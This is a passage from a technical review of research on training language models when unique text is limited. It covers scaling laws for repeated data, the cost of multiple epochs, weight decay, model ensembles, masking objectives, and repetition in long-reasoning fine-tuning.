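A law can fit past runs well and still predict new ones poorly. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the unique text and the computing budget, calculated the model size and number of epochs with the lowest predicted loss under each of three laws, and trained all three models. The table shows two of their three settings. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

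| Unique tokens and computing | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ operations | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

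The penalty law also gave the best model in the remaining setting, though by a smaller margin, and its models had the best average score on 19 language tasks. Its advantage comes from using larger models and fewer epochs. For a fixed computing budget and corpus, a larger model must train for fewer epochs, and the penalty grows faster with epochs than with parameters.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace this advice to the Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from an earlier study's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variance in their single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, the figure rose to 99%, and the effective-data law also favoured larger models.

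### Repeated text compared with fresh text

Chai and Xiong measured the cost of repetition without relying on a fitted law for fresh text. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, for 1 to 16 epochs. For each repeated run they trained another model of the same size on the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh. The excess loss, which is the difference between the two runs, followed

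excess loss ≈ 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)N/U

This formula explained 96% of the variance among the runs with a measurable penalty. N counts every parameter, including the embeddings (the table of vectors that represents the vocabulary), which make up more than half of the smallest model. With the embeddings included, the penalty depended on model size only through z.

A model with 300 million parameters trained for six epochs on 0.5 billion unique tokens has z = 5 × 0.3/0.5 = 3 and an excess loss of about 0.066 bits per byte. If it trains for the same number of epochs on 3 billion unique tokens, six times as many, z is 0.5 and the excess loss is about 0.010, nearly seven times lower.

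Repeated text can still be useful when the excess loss is above zero, although fresh text would have been better. For a model trained for R epochs on U tokens, Chai and Xiong find the number of fresh tokens, V, that would give the same loss in a single epoch. The value of a repeated token is then (V − U)/(RU − U). If four epochs on 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch on 3 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 2 billion fresh ones, so each is worth two thirds of a fresh token. In the experiments, a token repeated in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every training budget, and later repeats were worth less.

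They call the number of epochs at which this average value falls to one half the critical epoch count:

critical epoch count ≈ 2.7 (RU/N)^0.24

RU/N is the total number of training tokens per parameter. In the example with 0.5 billion unique tokens, the model trains on 10 tokens per parameter and the critical count is about 4.7 epochs, so six epochs are too many by this standard. With 3 billion unique tokens, it trains on 60 tokens per parameter and the critical count is about 7.2. Measured critical counts rose from four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter to between 10 and 12 at 300.

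To find the best way to divide a computing budget, which the critical count does not determine, Chai and Xiong add the excess loss to a Chinchilla law fitted to their single-epoch runs. With U fixed, the best model size and number of epochs at first both grow roughly as the square root of the budget. For 0.5 billion unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, close to the critical count, and further computing raises the loss. The calculation covers only models with at least five training tokens per parameter, so it mostly excludes the larger models and fewer epochs of Lovelace and colleagues.

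### When larger models tolerate fewer epochs

Earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition harms larger models more. The variable z explains the disagreement because z depends on N/U, and the studies held different quantities fixed as they raised N.

Chai and Xiong first trained models of eight sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. Loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, 8 for one with 252 million, and 4 for the largest, with 2 billion. The three smallest models, with 14 to 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. Each extra epoch adds N/U to z, which is 0.127 for the 127-million-parameter model and 2 for the 2-billion-parameter one. In the penalty law, an extra epoch reduces the loss caused by too little text by the same amount in both models, so the penalty outweighs the gain much sooner in the larger one.

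They then gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so that U grew with N. Each extra epoch added 0.4 to z at every model size, apart from the embeddings. On ordinary web text, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models therefore need fewer epochs when they have less unique text per parameter, as the classical ratio predicts, and are not inherently worse at learning from repeated text.

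### Equal counts, unequal losses

Chai and Xiong found several cases in which two runs with the same N, U and R ended with noticeably different losses. These three values therefore do not fully determine how much repetition raises the loss.

The order of the repeats made the largest difference. Ordinary training covers the whole corpus before repeating any text. Chai and Xiong instead divided the corpus into shards and repeated each one R times in a row before moving to the next. This raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, about seven times the excess loss in the example with 0.5 billion tokens. Shuffling the order of the shards within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

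Repeating shards consecutively also nearly removed the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the loss on new text and the loss on text from the training set. By this measure the models barely overfitted, but they predicted new text worse than models with a larger gap.

The type of text matters too. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, models trained on web text did better after 12 epochs than after one, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte. On GitHub code, models with the same N, U and R did worse after 12 epochs than after one, by 0.16 to 0.25. Chai and Xiong also trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven kinds of text. The loss rose more after its minimum on text with lower entropy, meaning a more predictable mix of tokens (correlation −0.89). By 16 epochs the loss on code was 0.16 above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen.

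Other choices had smaller or less consistent effects:

- **Concentration.** Repeating a third of the training text four times cost 0.004 bits per byte more than repeating half of it twice, although both runs had the same number of unique and total tokens.
- **Partial repetition.** When only part of the text repeats, the formula for z, scaled by the repeated share, overstates the cost about fourfold.
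- **Tokenisation.** Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass lowered the loss by 0.154 after 16 epochs but raised it by 0.010 after four.
- **Optimiser.** In a separate test with 32 epochs, one common training algorithm had an excess loss of 0.755 and another 0.608.

The variable z is a good predictor when the text and the training recipe stay the same. It is less reliable for comparing a model trained on code with one trained on books, or a standard run with one that uses an unusual training order. Chai and Xiong also trained without weight decay, a form of regularisation that greatly changes how much repetition harms the model.

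### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much as a ridge penalty shrinks the weights of a regression. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with decay strengths of 0.1 (the standard value), 0.5, 1 and 3, and fitted the one-constant penalty separately at each strength.

| Weight decay | Penalty constant P | Loss that no amount of text or parameters removes (E) |
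|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 lowers P by about 70%, although N and U are unchanged. Switching to a more heavily filtered corpus changes P by only about 5%. Strong weight decay also raises the loss when the training text is not repeated, so it helps only when a model trains on the same data enough times.

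With 250 million unique tokens, the predicted break-even point was about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Lovelace and colleagues tested this prediction with about three times as much computing. At a weight decay of 0.1, the run predicted to do best was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a perplexity of 23.13. At a weight decay of 1, it was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached a better perplexity of 20.34 despite the extra repetition.

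### Whether larger models can keep helping

Kim and colleagues tested whether, with regularisation, larger models always do better on a fixed amount of text. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size. When they trained every size for four epochs, the training loss fell as the models grew while the loss on new text rose, which is overfitting in the classical sense.

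They then tuned the weight decay as well. The best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With this tuning the loss fell at every step up in size, even though the largest model had seven parameters per unique token. The results fitted

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. The formula implies that larger models keep helping but soon have little left to gain. The 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within about 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, which is itself an extrapolation from four model sizes. Without strong weight decay, the best loss was 3.75.

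The ratio of parameters to unique tokens still matters in these experiments because it determines how much regularisation a model needs. The best weight decay rose with the number of parameters and fell with the number of tokens. When Kim and colleagues increased both together, the best weight decay stayed at about 0.8 and the best number of epochs at about 16.

Parameters can also help more when they are divided among separate models than when they are all in one. Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged the scores from which the models compute their probabilities. Three models together did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The models that worked best in a large group were trained for twice as many epochs and with half as much weight decay as the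 best single model, so each one overfitted more on its own. Random forests similarly benefit from averaging trees that individually fit noise. Kim and colleagues estimate that with many large models the loss would approach 3.17, which the standard method could match only with about five times as much text.

A small model can achieve most of this gain. Kim and colleagues used a group of eight models to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the generated and original text. This model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the original text alone.

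Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a remedy for overfitting that still helps when weight decay is strong. They drew on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues had reported that these models beat ordinary ones when text is limited. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result at a weight decay of 0.1, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from regularising the ordinary model too little.

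Masking still helped when combined with ordinary training. For each passage, Xu and colleagues added the loss on a copy with some input tokens masked, which discourages the model from relying on accidental details of the passage. On 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique text. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The largest improvement was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, only just above guessing.

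Their experiments also show that the Chinchilla formula fails under these conditions, even if D counts only unique tokens. Because it adds separate terms for parameters and text, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In practice, the benefit of more unique text grew with the size of the model. Xu and colleagues propose a law that combines the two terms:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

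Extra text makes little difference to a small model, where the term with N dominates, and extra parameters make little difference to a very large one, where the term with U dominates. The constant ρ sets how sharp the transition between these limits is. When fitted to runs on up to 300 million tokens, the law predicted the loss on 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

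This law describes models with the best regularisation for their size, so it has no overfitting penalty and the loss never rises with N. The amount of unique text still limits how good a model can become. These experiments used at most 400 million unique tokens and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models use.

### Rising loss and better answers

A model can overfit during fine-tuning, as measured by its loss, and still become more useful. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained existing models on examples of long step-by-step reasoning, keeping the number of weight updates fixed while varying the number of different examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than the same model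 trained for one epoch on 51,200 examples.

The 400 examples contain at most 4 million tokens, so the model had at least 1,750 parameters per token. As the number of epochs rose, the model memorised the examples and its loss on new examples of the same kind increased, but its test scores improved. The scores improved partly because models trained for 32 epochs finished 89% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 24% for models trained for one epoch. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training, but they leave the cause open.

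Repetition helped only up to a point. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 29% on the same tests after eight epochs, but 12% when the same number of updates was spread over 128 epochs.
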